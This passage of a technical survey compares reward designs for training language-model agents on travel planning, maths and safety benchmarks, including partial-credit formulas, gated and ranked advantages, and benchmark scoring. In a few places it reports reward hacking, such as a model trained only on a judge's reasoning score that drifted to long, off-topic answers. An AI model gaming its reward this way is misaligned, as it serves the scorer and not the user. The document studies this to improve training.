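Suppose a request involves all 13 constraints, eight commonsense and five from the user, and the plan meets all but the budget. In Planner-R1's formula, $c$ and $C$ are 1, $u$ is 0.8 and $U$ is 0. Stage 1 gives the plan 1 + 0.8 + 1, or 2.8 out of 5, and Stage 2 gives it 1 out of 3. Stage 3 and DeepTravel's rule both give it 0.

Cheng, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior2Trip*, trained an agent that infers a traveller's preferences from past clicks and bookings. Their reward is

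$$R = F\,(c + u) - E$$

where $F$ is again a format gate, $c$ and $u$ score commonsense and preferences, and $E$ is 1 if any tool or memory call returned an error. If both scores are shares of constraints met, the plan that breaks the budget earns 1.8 out of 2.

In *Beyond the Trade-off*, a study of general instruction following, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) use no gate at all. An instruction might ask for JSON, a word limit and a particular author's style. Fixed rules score the first kind of constraint 0 or 1, a small trained model estimates the probability that the answer meets the second kind, and the reward is the plain average:

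$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

Applied to the travel plan, this gives 12/13, or 0.92.

Whether such rewards encourage incomplete plans depends on what the last constraint is worth. Suppose a model can reliably meet 12 constraints. It could also search for a cheaper combination that meets all 13, but if the search fails, it runs out of steps and returns nothing. The last column shows how often the search must succeed for the attempt to raise the average reward:

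| Reward | 12 of 13 constraints | All 13 | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner-R1, Stage 1 | 2.8 | 5 | 56% |
| Planner-R1, Stage 2 | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Planner-R1, Stage 3 | 0 | 1 | Any above 0% |
| DeepTravel | 0 | 1 | Any above 0% |
| Behavior2Trip | 1.8 | 2 | 90% |
| Plain average | 0.92 | 1 | 92% |

Stage 1 gives partial credit but rewards a fully valid plan much more. Meeting one more user constraint usually adds 0.2 to the reward, but meeting the last one adds 2.2 because it also completes the category and the plan. Behavior2Trip's formula and the plain average have no such bonus, so the model gains little by risking a nearly valid plan to reach a valid one.

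Zhu and colleagues write that all their weightings have the same optimal policy. This is true if the model can learn to succeed on every request, since a perfect plan earns the maximum in every stage. If it can't, whether a risk is worth taking depends on the stage. For example, if the model has a 40% chance of finding the cheaper combination, searching for it has a lower expected reward than the safe plan in Stage 1 but a higher one in Stages 2 and 3.

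Behavior2Trip's penalty for errors can rank a perfect plan below one that breaks the budget. The perfect plan earns 1 if one tool call failed along the way, while the over-budget plan earns 1.8 if no calls failed. An agent that makes a mistake, reads the error message and corrects itself loses half its reward. The penalty also covers errors that are not the agent's fault, such as outages. Wu and colleagues' successful examples averaged 9.2 tool calls. If each call had a 5% chance of hitting an outage, 38% of rollouts of that length would lose the point.

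Cheng and colleagues found that removing the penalty reduced the share of readable plans from 96.5% to 86.7%, because the agent got stuck repeating failed calls. The share that met every constraint fell only from 4.75% to 4.32%, a difference of about ten plans across 2,400 test requests, which could be chance. They did not test the format gate separately. A smaller penalty, or one for repeating a failed call, might stop the loops without ranking flawed plans above perfect ones.

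### Do models settle for nearly valid plans?

The usual objection to partial credit is that a model can earn most of it with unusable plans. This seems to have happened in Planner-R1's Stage 2 runs. Zhu and colleagues report that three of the five 8B runs collapsed, but the models still returned readable plans 99.9% of the time. On average, 48.6% of the plans met every user constraint, with an interval of ±16.3 points, so the collapsed runs must have done fairly well on this too. The share that met every commonsense constraint was 30.2% ± 51.9, which is almost exactly what two runs near 75% and three near zero would produce.

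The three collapsed runs had apparently learned to earn the point for the user's constraints but not the point for commonsense, which required a plan to meet all eight commonsense constraints at once. This partial credit had caused the collapse, and Stage 1 fixed it by giving credit for each of the eight constraints separately, which raised the share to 69.0% ± 6.9.

There is little sign elsewhere of models settling for partial credit. Both Planner-R1 models kept improving on Stage 1 long after 500 steps, with the partial credit still in place. After about 800 steps, the 8B model's remaining failures were mostly invented items and overspending, and the 32B model's were mostly unsuitable lodging and overspending. A budget depends on every booking in the trip, so these failures seem to reflect how hard the constraints are to meet rather than a model settling for partial credit.

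The 32B model satisfied 74.2% of individual user constraints after Stage 1 and 60.8% after Stage 3, while the share of fully successful plans was about the same. Partial credit may have improved the failing plans without reducing the number of valid ones, though the interval for Stage 3 is wide enough that there may be no difference. Improving failed plans has some value because a traveller can often repair a plan that breaks one rule.

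Even the plain average improved complete success. When Ren and colleagues trained a 7B reasoning model on it, the share of IFEval prompts on which the model followed every instruction rose from 61.7% to 71.7%. The share was 69.9% when they rounded the estimated probabilities to 0 or 1, which makes the reward less graded, and 67.5% when they replaced the fixed rules with the trained scoring model. They did not compare the average with an all-or-nothing reward, which might have done better still.

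Like the weighted sum in the Lisbon example, the average can rank a broken file above a working one. It is suitable when an instruction's constraints matter about equally and a response that misses one is still usable, such as an essay that misses its word limit.

### Soft scores are a different temptation

All the credit in Planner-R1 comes from constraints, so a plan cannot make up for breaking one by being pleasant. Once the reward includes soft scores, it can. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TourPlanner*, measured this trade on TripTailor, a benchmark of trips in Chinese cities. Several agents first agree on a plan, and a trained model then refines it. Its reward is

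$$R = R_{\text{hard}} + \alpha(\eta)\,R_{\text{soft}} \qquad\qquad \alpha(\eta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-28(\eta - 0.75)}}$$

$R_{\text{hard}}$ covers requirements such as real places and valid visiting hours, and $R_{\text{soft}}$ covers qualities such as short routes and fit with the user. $\eta$ measures how well the plan meets the hard requirements.

| Version of the plan | Passes all rationality checks | Final pass rate | Route length relative to a real trip |
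|---|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 89.4% | 55.4% | 2.21 |
| Refined by the untrained model | 81.3% | 47.1% | 2.59 |
| Refined after training on a plain sum | 67.9% | 47.5% | 1.91 |
| Refined after training with the gate | 88.7% | 56.1% | 2.15 |

The model trained on the plain sum found the shortest routes but broke more rules than the untrained model. The gate prevented most of these extra violations. But the gated model raised the final pass rate by only 0.7 points over the plans before refinement, so much of its advantage in the table comes from not making the plans worse.

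Despite its name, this gate lets plans that break a few rules keep most of their soft credit. If $\eta$ is the share of constraints met, a plan that meets 9 of 13 keeps 17% of its soft credit, one that meets 10 keeps 63%, and one that meets 12 keeps 99%. A plan that breaks only one rule loses almost no soft credit, so only $R_{\text{hard}}$ discourages breaking that rule. The gate mainly stops a model from earning soft credit with plans that break many rules.

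### Removing partial credit later

The experiments give little support for removing partial credit once the model has learned the basics, a step meant to avoid any bad habits that partial credit might teach. In Planner-R1, the 8B model scored 27.1% with the curriculum and 39.9% with Stage 1 throughout. The curriculum run used Stage 2, the reward on which three runs had got stuck, for 300 of its 500 steps. The 32B model did slightly better with the curriculum, but the difference was within the uncertainty.

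Wu and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their schedule raised the pass rate by 1.8 points for the 1.5B model and 2.9 for the 3B model, but lowered it by 5.8 for the 7B model, compared with adding all the sub-scores throughout. They recommend schedules for small models and constant partial credit for large ones. But they give one figure per setting without an interval, and the intervals in Planner-R1 run from ±4 to ±23 points wherever training worked at all, so differences of two or three points can't settle the question.

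The choice of algorithm made at least as much difference as the choice of reward. With the Stage 2 type of reward, the 1.5B model scored 30.1% with GRPO and 36.9% with DAPO, which discards groups whose rewards are all equal. With GRPO, this model scored between 30.1% and 34.9% across the four rewards compared. But the 7B model, trained on all the sub-scores, scored lower with DAPO (58.4%) than with GRPO (62.8%).

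Both studies fixed the timing of their schedules in advance. A designer could instead switch to the all-or-nothing reward once the model passes often enough to learn from it, which neither study tried. At a pass rate of 1%, about 8% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success, compared with 57% at a pass rate of 10%.

Ren and colleagues change the task during training instead of the reward. They split each instruction with five constraints into versions with one to five. Training on only the full instructions lowered the IFEval score from 71.7% to 67.7%. This is better evidence for including easier tasks than for removing partial credit, because the reward was calculated as the same average throughout.

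### Performance on other tasks

The two TravelPlanner studies seem to disagree most about what training does to a model's other abilities. Wu and colleagues gave their agents a Wikipedia search tool and tested them on seven sets of factual questions. These are the average scores:

| Model | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 8.6% | 13.4% | 18.1% |
| After fine-tuning only | 11.5% | 30.7% | 41.9% |
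| All sub-scores added | 24.3% | 31.6% | 36.7% |
| Complete categories and success | 25.6% | 34.2% | 42.9% |
| Success only | 21.8% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| From all sub-scores to success only | 16.9% | 35.0% | 41.1% |

They conclude that overly dense rewards make a model too specialised, because the 7B model lost five points when it trained on all the sub-scores. But it also lost three points with the all-or-nothing reward, the least dense of all, and the 1.5B model more than doubled its score with the dense reward. At 7B, the two rewards with the highest pass rates on TravelPlanner had the lowest scores here. The model may lose some general ability as it gets better at travel planning, whichever reward it trains on.

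Zhu and colleagues report mostly gains. After 2,000 steps, their 32B model improved on all seven measures of planning, instruction following and customer service. Its score for planning trips from information in the prompt rose from 11.3% to 19.5%. They measured these gains against the model before any training, whereas Wu and colleagues measured their loss against the fine-tuned model. Compared with the original 7B model, even training with the dense reward doubled the score, from 18.1% to 36.7%.

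In both studies, some scores fell with longer training. Planner-R1's 8B model scored 14.0% on trip planning after 2,000 steps and 10.7% after 3,000, below the 12.9% it had started with. When Wu and colleagues increased the training requests for their 3B model from 1,000 to 2,000, its TravelPlanner pass rate rose by 0.9 points, but its average on the factual questions fell by 2.8 points.

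## Rubrics and safety priorities: ranking objectives in the training update

In the travel experiments, the reward formula set the priorities, so the training update received one number per plan. Several recent methods instead keep correctness and quality as separate scores and apply the priority when they calculate the update. GDPO also keeps its rewards separate, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them takes priority.

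### Comparing quality only among correct answers

In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20,000 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. When correctness was the only reward, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters soon had fewer useful comparisons to learn from. The share of answers with an advantage of zero rose from about 40% to 69% because more groups of eight answers were entirely correct. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% and then fell to 43.0%.

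They added a score for the reasoning. A language model compares each solution with a reference and gives 1 for a complete and correct argument, 0.5 for one with small errors or gaps, and 0 for one with fatal errors. When this score was the only reward, accuracy reached 44.0%, then fell to 2.4% as answers grew to about 6,500 tokens and the reward rose to its maximum. In one test, the collapsed model began a number theory problem sensibly in all three attempts, but each time switched to the same unrelated exercise about vectors and answered that instead.

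PAPO calculates two advantages and adds them. With $c_i$ for correctness (0 or 1) and $q_i$ for the reasoning score, they are

$$A_{\text{out},i} = \frac{c_i - \text{mean}_{\text{all}}(c)}{\text{std}_{\text{all}}(c)} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{proc},i} = \frac{q_i - \text{mean}_{\text{correct}}(q)}{\text{std}_{\text{correct}}(q)}$$

The first compares all eight answers. The second compares only the correct ones, and it is zero for wrong answers and for groups with fewer than two correct answers.

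In the TripScore group with seven usable plans and one format failure, GRPO gave the best and weakest usable plans advantages only 0.26 apart, because the failure accounted for nearly all the variance. If we apply PAPO's method to the same plans, each usable plan gets +0.38 for passing and the failing one gets −2.65. PAPO then compares quality among only the seven usable plans, which adds 1.53 to the best plan's advantage and subtracts 1.62 from the weakest's.

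| Plan | TripScore reward | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under PAPO's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best usable plan | 3.1 | +0.50 | +1.91 |
| Weakest usable plan | 2.6 | +0.24 | −1.24 |
| Format failure | −3 | −2.64 | −2.65 |

The best and weakest usable plans are now 3.14 apart, the same as if no plan had failed. As in GDPO, the size of the penalty has no effect. However, training now discourages the weakest usable plan quite strongly.

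This could push a correct answer below a wrong one. With $k$ correct answers among $n$, the gap that correctness creates is $n/\sqrt{k(n-k)}$, and the reasoning score can take at most $\sqrt{k-1}$ from a correct answer. The order is therefore safe if

$$k(k-1)(n-k) < n^2$$

For groups of eight, the left side is at most 60 and the right side is 64, so PAPO's order narrowly holds. It can fail once groups reach nine. If a group of sixteen has eight correct answers and one of them is less well argued than the other seven, that one gets 1 − 2.65 = −1.65, while the wrong answers get −1.

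### What PAPO improved

These are the best OlympiadBench results for the 7B model under each reward:

| Training signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.3% |
| Reasoning score only | 44.0%, before the collapse |
| Correctness × reasoning score | 46.7% |
| Two advantages, both compared over all answers | 49.6% |
| PAPO | 51.3% |

Across five models, PAPO raised OlympiadBench accuracy by 3.3 to 6.1 points. It won 28 of 30 comparisons on six benchmarks and lost the other two, both with the smallest Qwen model.

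The product must do worse than PAPO because of groups that mix correct and wrong answers. Tan and colleagues partly blame groups in which every answer is correct, saying that similar reasoning scores leave almost no advantage there. But in such a group the product equals the reasoning score, and dividing by the standard deviation gives exactly the advantages that PAPO gives. Suppose instead that four answers in a group are wrong and the four correct ones have reasoning scores of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The product gives the well-argued answers +1.51, the flawed ones +0.30 and the wrong ones −0.90. PAPO gives +2, 0 and −1, so it separates good from flawed reasoning much more clearly.

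Two control experiments are more informative than the benchmark wins. When Tan and colleagues replaced the reasoning scores with random ones, the model finished at 37% to 39%, below the 43.0% it reached with correctness alone, so breaking ties is not enough unless the scores are informative. When they used length as the quality score, the model finished at 40.5% if they compared length only among correct answers, and at 1.7% if they compared it among all answers. Restricting the comparison to correct answers prevented the worst of the damage from a bad quality score, but didn't make the score a good one.

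The method still magnifies mistakes by the judge. In a test sample, the judge marked down four of the 238 correct answers that human annotators considered fully sound. If such errors are independent, about one in eight groups of eight perfect answers would contain at least one error. If the judge wrongly marked down a single answer in such a group, that answer would get −2.65, the same as a lone failure in an otherwise correct group. When a group has only two correct answers, any difference between their scores becomes +1 and −1. The three-level scale helps here because it ignores differences too small to change the level.

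Accuracy was about four points higher with groups of eight than with groups of four. Using a larger judge with a five-level scale raised accuracy from 51.3% to 54.7%.

### Replacing rewards with ranks

A more drastic way to stop large penalties from dominating is to discard the size of every reward. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, sort the answers in a group and give the best an advantage of +2, the worst −2, and the rest equally spaced values in between:

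$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4\,(\text{rank}_i - 1)}{G-1}$$

They designed this for reward models, whose training on pairs of answers teaches them which answer is better but not reliably by how much.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on summarisation, chat and instruction following. GPT-5 preferred summaries from the GOPO-trained 8B model to those from the GRPO-trained version in 52% to 61% of comparisons, depending on the training step and sampling temperature. In chat, the range was 46% to 59%. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. Part of this speed may come from larger updates, because the average squared advantage in groups of eight is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO. They do not report a GRPO run with its advantages scaled up to match.

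GOPO has no gate. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) adds one by ranking answers first by correctness and then by a reasoning score. Answers that tie on both share their average rank. In the paper's example with six answers, a wrong answer has the highest reasoning score. GOPO would give it +2, while G3PO gives it −0.4, below every correct answer.

Here is what the same rule would do to four travel plans, compared with the other methods:

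| Plan | Quality | GRPO, failure earns 0 | GRPO, failure earns −10 | PAPO's method | Gate first, then quality rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.90 | +1.32 | +0.63 | +1.99 | +2.00 |
| Dull | 0.51 | +0.10 | +0.55 | −0.10 | +0.67 |
| Equally dull | 0.50 | +0.07 | +0.55 | −0.16 | −0.67 |
| Fails a gate | | −1.49 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −2.00 |

Under the ranking, the last column would be the same whether a failure earned −10 or −10,000. But the ranking also places the two dull plans, whose scores differ by only 0.01, as far apart as the excellent plan and the better dull one. Training then encourages one dull plan and discourages the other, though the difference between them may be noise. PAPO's method keeps the two close together because it preserves relative distances within the group.

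The step from the weakest valid plan to the failing plan is also the same size. Passing plans always rank above failing ones, but at the boundary a broken gate lowers the advantage no more than a 0.01 drop in quality does. On average, passing plans still stay well ahead. In any mixed group without ties, their average advantage exceeds that of the failing plans by $2G/(G-1)$, or 2.29 for groups of eight, however many fail.

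Pronesti and colleagues tested the method with a 7B model on two medical tasks. In judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could bias its results, G3PO averaged 59.5%, GRPO 57.7% and GOPO 54.7%. On medical exam questions, G3PO scored 65.2% and GRPO 62.7%. In these runs GRPO used only the correctness score and GOPO only the reasoning score, while G3PO used both. Pronesti and colleagues also report that G3PO outperformed tuned weighted sums and GDPO when these used the same two scores, which is better evidence that the ordering helps.

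When every answer in a group is wrong, G3PO still ranks them by reasoning score and gives the most persuasive one +2. The four broken Lisbon files raised the same problem. A designer could fix this by giving failing outputs no quality score. In a group where every output fails, they would then all tie, and the tie rule would give each an advantage of zero.

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, had earlier used a longer list of criteria for mathematics and logic problems, ranking answers by correctness, then by length, then by a reward model's preference. Sorting lengths into bins usually kept a difference of a few tokens from deciding the rank. They then limited how strongly training could discourage a correct answer or encourage a wrong one. Adding a small bonus for rank to the correctness score worked slightly better than training on the ranks alone, which fits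 the concern that a pure ranking gives the gate too little weight.

A Pareto ranking can also leave some outputs unordered, because one output beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) reports that such a method met every constraint in 90.1% of instruction-following tests, compared with 88.6% for GDPO. The gain is small, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.5 points across three seeds. Pareto ranking suits constraints of equal importance, but it can't give a valid file priority over good style.

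### Putting harmlessness before helpfulness

For questions about self-harm, medicine or law, a refusal may be safe but useless to the person asking. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, trained models to put harmlessness first and helpfulness second without using human ratings. Their method works in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt and scores each from 1 to 10 for harmlessness and for helpfulness. It then writes an improved answer and scores that too.
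2. A filter keeps the prompt only if the improved answer beats all the others on both scores. A second filter removes prompts whose scores vary too much or too little to be informative.
3. The remaining answers form pairs. The more harmless answer wins, and helpfulness decides when harmlessness is equal.
4. Training makes the winner of each pair more likely relative to the loser. Pairs with a larger difference in total score count for more.

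The last step weakens the priority on harmlessness because it weights each pair of answers by the difference between their total scores. Suppose one answer scores 9 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness, and another scores 7 and 6. The first is preferred because it is more harmless, but both total 13, so the pair gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from it. If the first answer instead scores 9 and 2 and the second scores 8 and 9, the first is still preferred, and the pair gets a large weight. The model then learns to give up seven points of helpfulness for one point of harmlessness.

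Huang and colleagues prove that their approach preserves the order, but the proof assumes a sum with a large enough weight on harmlessness, and the pair weights count both scores equally. They also define their goal as reaching a safety threshold before improving helpfulness, but the pairs contain no threshold, so a rise in harmlessness from 9 to 10 still outranks any gain in helpfulness.

Many pairs don't test the priority, because the improved answer wins on both scores and any weighted sum with positive weights would also rank it higher. If the model writes three answers and an improved one, three of the six possible pairs are of this kind.

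These are GPT-4o's ratings for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of risky prompts:

| Model | SafeRLHF, harmless | SafeRLHF, helpful | WildGuard, harmless | WildGuard, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.62 | 5.23 | 8.22 | 6.09 |
| Fine-tuned on the winning answers | 9.68 | 5.57 | 9.79 | 3.20 |
| SPA | 9.90 | 7.14 | 8.85 | 6.22 |

On SafeRLHF, SPA improved both helpfulness and harmlessness. A baseline that built its pairs from a weighted sum, with harmlessness weighted nine times as heavily as helpfulness, matched SPA's harmlessness score of 9.90 but scored only 6.17 for helpfulness. Another baseline, in which the model criticises and revises its own answers, was more helpful (7.68) but less harmless (9.65).

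To compare these systems with one number, Huang and colleagues went back to a weighted average that counted harmlessness 5, 10 or 20 times as much as helpfulness. SPA came first on SafeRLHF with all three weights. On WildGuard, the same average would favour plain fine-tuning over SPA at any harmlessness weight above about 3.2, and so would a strict order that puts harmlessness first. The choice of judge matters even more here. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated SPA as clearly more harmless than the fine-tuned model on WildGuard, at 8.22 compared with 7.46, and gave the two about equal scores for helpfulness.

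### Choosing a teacher by priority

Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, use the priority order to decide which of several teachers corrects an answer. The teachers are copies of one model, each trained by reinforcement learning for a different objective. The student, another copy, writes an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities at each point in that answer towards the chosen teacher's.

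The simpler experiment ranks correctness first, then reasoning quality, then conciseness. The reasoning specialist is the teacher for the first two objectives, so it handles wrong answers and correct answers whose reasoning scores below their group's average. If a correct answer's reasoning is good enough but the answer is less concise than average, it goes to the conciseness specialist. An answer that passes all three tests has no outside teacher.

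Unlike GRPO, this method can teach correctness even when every answer in a group is wrong, because the correctness specialist still corrects each answer.

A lower-priority teacher might still recommend something that a higher-priority one would oppose. Let $d$ be the chosen teacher's correction, a list of changes to the log-probability of each possible token, and let $h$ be the correction of a higher-priority teacher. The method removes the part of $d$ that points against $h$:

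$$d \leftarrow d - \frac{\min(d \cdot h,\ 0)}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\,h$$

In a simplified case with two tokens, the conciseness teacher raises "so" by 3 and lowers "check" by 2, while the reasoning teacher only raises "check" by 1. The dot product of these two changes is −2, so the formula cancels the drop for "check" and keeps the rise for "so".

Jang and colleagues tested this on a Cohere model with about 30 billion parameters, using three sets of competition mathematics problems. Their baselines included a model made by averaging the specialists' parameters, GDPO, and a gated reward that gave credit for reasoning and conciseness only when the answer was correct.

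| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.1% | 0.719 | 0.785 |
| Reasoning specialist alone | 74.4% | 0.770 | 0.796 |
| Averaged specialists, weighted towards reasoning | 73.5% | 0.762 | 0.797 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 55.9% | 0.640 | 0.886 |
| GDPO, correctness weighted 25 times | 70.0% | 0.717 | 0.810 |
| Gated reward | 73.4% | 0.739 | 0.799 |
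| Priority-based teachers | 74.5% | 0.772 | 0.798 |

GDPO's collapse is weak evidence about teachers because its conciseness reward also went to wrong answers, while the conciseness specialist had learned from a reward for correct answers only. The gated reward is a fairer comparison, and it came within 1.1 points of Jang and colleagues' method on accuracy. They report the share of the best specialist's improvement that the student kept, which makes the difference look larger, at 103% for their method and 70% for the gated reward. Three training runs of their method had a standard deviation of 0.5 points in accuracy, and they ran the gated reward only once.

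With four teachers and five objectives, accuracy was 74.8%. The student kept 91% of the accuracy gain and 89% of the gain in correct reasoning, compared with 57% and 56% under the gated reward. Choosing teachers at random lowered accuracy below the starting model's, so the order matters. Removing opposed corrections raised the retained accuracy gain from 54% to 91%, though this result also comes from single runs. In the two-teacher experiment, that step affected only 0.6% of answers.

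The priority holds strictly when the method assigns a teacher, but only approximately after that. The filter, which Jang and colleagues call a local heuristic, works token by token, and removing a conflict with one teacher can bring back a conflict with another.

Long priority lists also leave few answers for the last teachers. Suppose 70% of answers are correct and each later test passes half of the answers that reach it. After one such test, 35% of all answers are left for the conciseness check, and after three, only about 9% are left. In the four-teacher experiment, scores for verifying the answer and for efficient reasoning ended slightly lower than they started.

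The method also takes far more work than a gated reward. Jang and colleagues trained candidate specialists for seven objectives, each for 300 steps, before they trained the student for another 40 or 80 steps. In the four-teacher experiment, the reasoning specialist alone, with an accuracy of 75.2%, was slightly better than the student on the first three objectives. The student was better only on efficiency and conciseness, the two lowest priorities. The differences in accuracy and correct reasoning are within the uncertainty, but strictly following the priority order would mean using that specialist and not training the student.

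## TREK and Trip+: reporting pass rates and quality on a benchmark

A benchmark can report its scores separately, unlike a training reward, but readers still tend to look for a single ranking. TREK, a travel benchmark from 2026, counts only perfect plans in its headline figure, while Trip+, another travel benchmark from that year, averages partial scores.

### TREK's all-or-nothing scores

In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 800 travel requests. No valid plan exists for 267 of the requests, because they name something that isn't in the database, need a direct flight that no airline runs, or set a budget below the cheapest possible trip. The only correct answer to these is a refusal that gives the right reason.

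All the flights, hotels and sights are synthetic, so fixed rules can check every plan without a language model as judge. Each request also comes with a reference answer that gets full marks, which rules out a standard that nobody could meet. The rules cover four categories:

- satisfaction: the plan includes everything the user asked for, suits the type of traveller, covers every city and stays within budget
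- truthfulness: every item exists in the database
- executability: visits fall within opening hours, with enough time to travel between them
- infeasibility: the model refuses impossible requests for the right reason

A plan passes a category only if it gets full marks on every check in that category. Some checks give partial credit, so a plan 25% over budget scores 0.37 for budget and one 50% over scores 0.14, but both fail the category. Qi and colleagues rejected a graded score for truthfulness because one invented hotel among 20 bookings would lower the score by only 5%, even though the traveller would have nowhere to stay.

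Hard gates also reject any plan that books nothing, invents an item, omits something the user named, or schedules most visits outside opening hours. A plan with any of these faults already falls short of full marks on at least one check, so the gates have little effect on the headline figure.

That figure is the share of the 533 solvable requests for which the plan passes everything. Qi and colleagues report refusals separately because the best models already handle them well. For GPT-5.6, one figure for all 800 requests would be 63%, compared with 46.2% for the solvable ones. These are the results in percent:

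| Model | Perfect plans | Satisfaction | Truthfulness | Executability | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 46.2 | 50.7 | 94.9 | 86.3 | 97.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17.1 | 32.8 | 92.9 | 44.8 | 93.6 |
| GLM-5 | 13.1 | 31.3 | 90.1 | 41.5 | 91.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 12.0 | 25.5 | 85.7 | 28.7 | 84.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 11.8 | 29.8 | 87.1 | 34.3 | 86.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5 | 19.9 | 81.6 | 40.2 | 75.7 |
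| Grok-4.3 | 7.5 | 23.1 | 76.2 | 15.8 | 86.9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 6.6 | 22.7 | 86.9 | 26.5 | 87.3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5.8 | 15.8 | 81.2 | 29.6 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.9 | 30.2 | 94.6 | 14.1 | 91.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.9 | 12.0 | 65.5 | 26.1 | 74.5 |
| Nova-2-Lite | 2.6 | 8.4 | 77.5 | 18.2 | 28.8 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.4 | 3.4 | 65.3 | 22.9 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.4 | 6.9 | 60.0 | 3.9 | 23.2 |
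| Nova-Pro | 0.0 | 5.1 | 72.2 | 6.8 | 59.9 |

The top score depends largely on one check: whether a plan meets the needs implied by the type of traveller. GPT-5.6 fails it on 53.7% of the requests where it applies, and fails no other check on more than 13.3%. This check is also the most debatable. For each type of traveller, Qi and colleagues list suitable facilities, and a booking usually passes if it has any one of them. A hotel with Braille signs but no step-free entrance therefore passes for a disabled traveller. A hotel for a photographer fails unless it offers scenic rooms, sunrise calls or photography packages. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their sources support the traveller types but not the exact lists. In an all-or-nothing category, a plan can fail because of a rule like this alone.

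Lowering the pass mark on each check from 1 to 0.95, to test whether the standard is too strict, changed the result for at most one request per model. This is weak evidence about strictness, because the lower mark allows a budget overrun of about 1%, but a plan that meets nine of ten implied needs still fails.

### Three rankings of the same models

Qi and colleagues also combine the four category scores into a geometric mean:

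$$\text{Overall} = (S \times T \times E \times I)^{1/4}$$

They argue that an arithmetic mean would let perfect truthfulness make up for trips that nobody could follow. For three of the models, the two means and the share of perfect plans give three different orders:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Perfect plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.5 (1st) | 43.7 (2nd) | 4.9 (3rd) |
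| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 55.8 (2nd) | 46.2 (1st) | 6.6 (2nd) |
| Grok-4.3 | 50.5 (3rd) | 39.4 (3rd) | 7.5 (1st) |

DeepSeek rarely invents anything and handles refusals well, but only 14.1% of its plans are executable. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so it rises more when the same number of points is added to a lower score. Adding ten points to executability would raise DeepSeek's geometric mean to 50.0, while adding ten to satisfaction would raise it to 46.9. Either change would add 2.5 to the arithmetic mean.

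The share of perfect plans depends on whether the same plans pass every category, which neither mean measures. Suppose half of a model's plans satisfy the traveller and half are executable. Anywhere from none to half of the plans could then be perfect, depending on how much the two groups overlap, and both means would stay the same. If passes in the first three categories were independent, about 2.8% of Grok's plans would be perfect. The actual figure is 7.5%, so Grok's passes tend to fall on the same plans. DeepSeek's figure is 4.9%, much closer to the 4.0% that independence would give.

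Grok's lead is uncertain, though, because it is based on 40 perfect plans compared with 35 and 26, and the 95% intervals overlap. The arithmetic and geometric rankings of all 15 models nearly agree, with a rank correlation of 0.96, and GPT-5.6 is first on every measure.

A single category score of zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, so Qi and colleagues set a small floor on each category score. No published category score is zero, so the floor probably did not affect these results, but it could decide the ranking in other cases. For example, a system that scores 90% in three categories and zero in the fourth has a geometric mean of 29% with a floor of 0.01, 16% with a floor of 0.001 and 3% with a floor of one in a million. A system that scores 20% in every category would rank below it with the 0.01 floor and above it with the two smaller floors.

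### Trip+ and averages within families

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 153 conversations with 570 user messages in total. After each message, the agent has to write a plan, ask a question, or explain that no plan is possible. If it makes the wrong choice, the evaluator records an error and skips the quality scores.

Plans that pass get four scores: feasibility, the share of hard constraints met, soft preferences, and ratings by language models that play the traveller. The overall score is the plain average of the four, so high preference scores and ratings can offset a broken hard constraint.

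The hard-constraint score, like TravelPlanner's micro pass rate, doesn't show how many plans meet every constraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 90%, which could mean that 90% of its plans met every constraint and the rest met none, or that every plan missed one constraint in ten.

Each soft rule gives 1, 0.5 or 0. For a traveller who wants a relaxed pace, for example, one rule gives 1 for up to three sights on the busiest day, 0.5 for four and 0 for five or more. The rules belong to four families: comfort and pace, transport, budget, and interests. Chen and colleagues average the rules within each family first, then average the families:

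$$P = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{d \in A}\left(\frac{1}{|R_d|}\sum_{r \in R_d} s_r\right)$$

Here $s_r$ is the score for rule $r$, $R_d$ is the set of rules that apply in family $d$, and $A$ is the set of families with at least one such rule. The order of averaging matters when one family has many more rules than the others:

| Family | Number of rules | Average score, relaxed plan | Average score, rushed plan |
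|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort and pace | 8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Transport | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Budget | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Interests | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average of all 12 rules** | | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| **Average of the four families** | | 0.25 | 0.81 |

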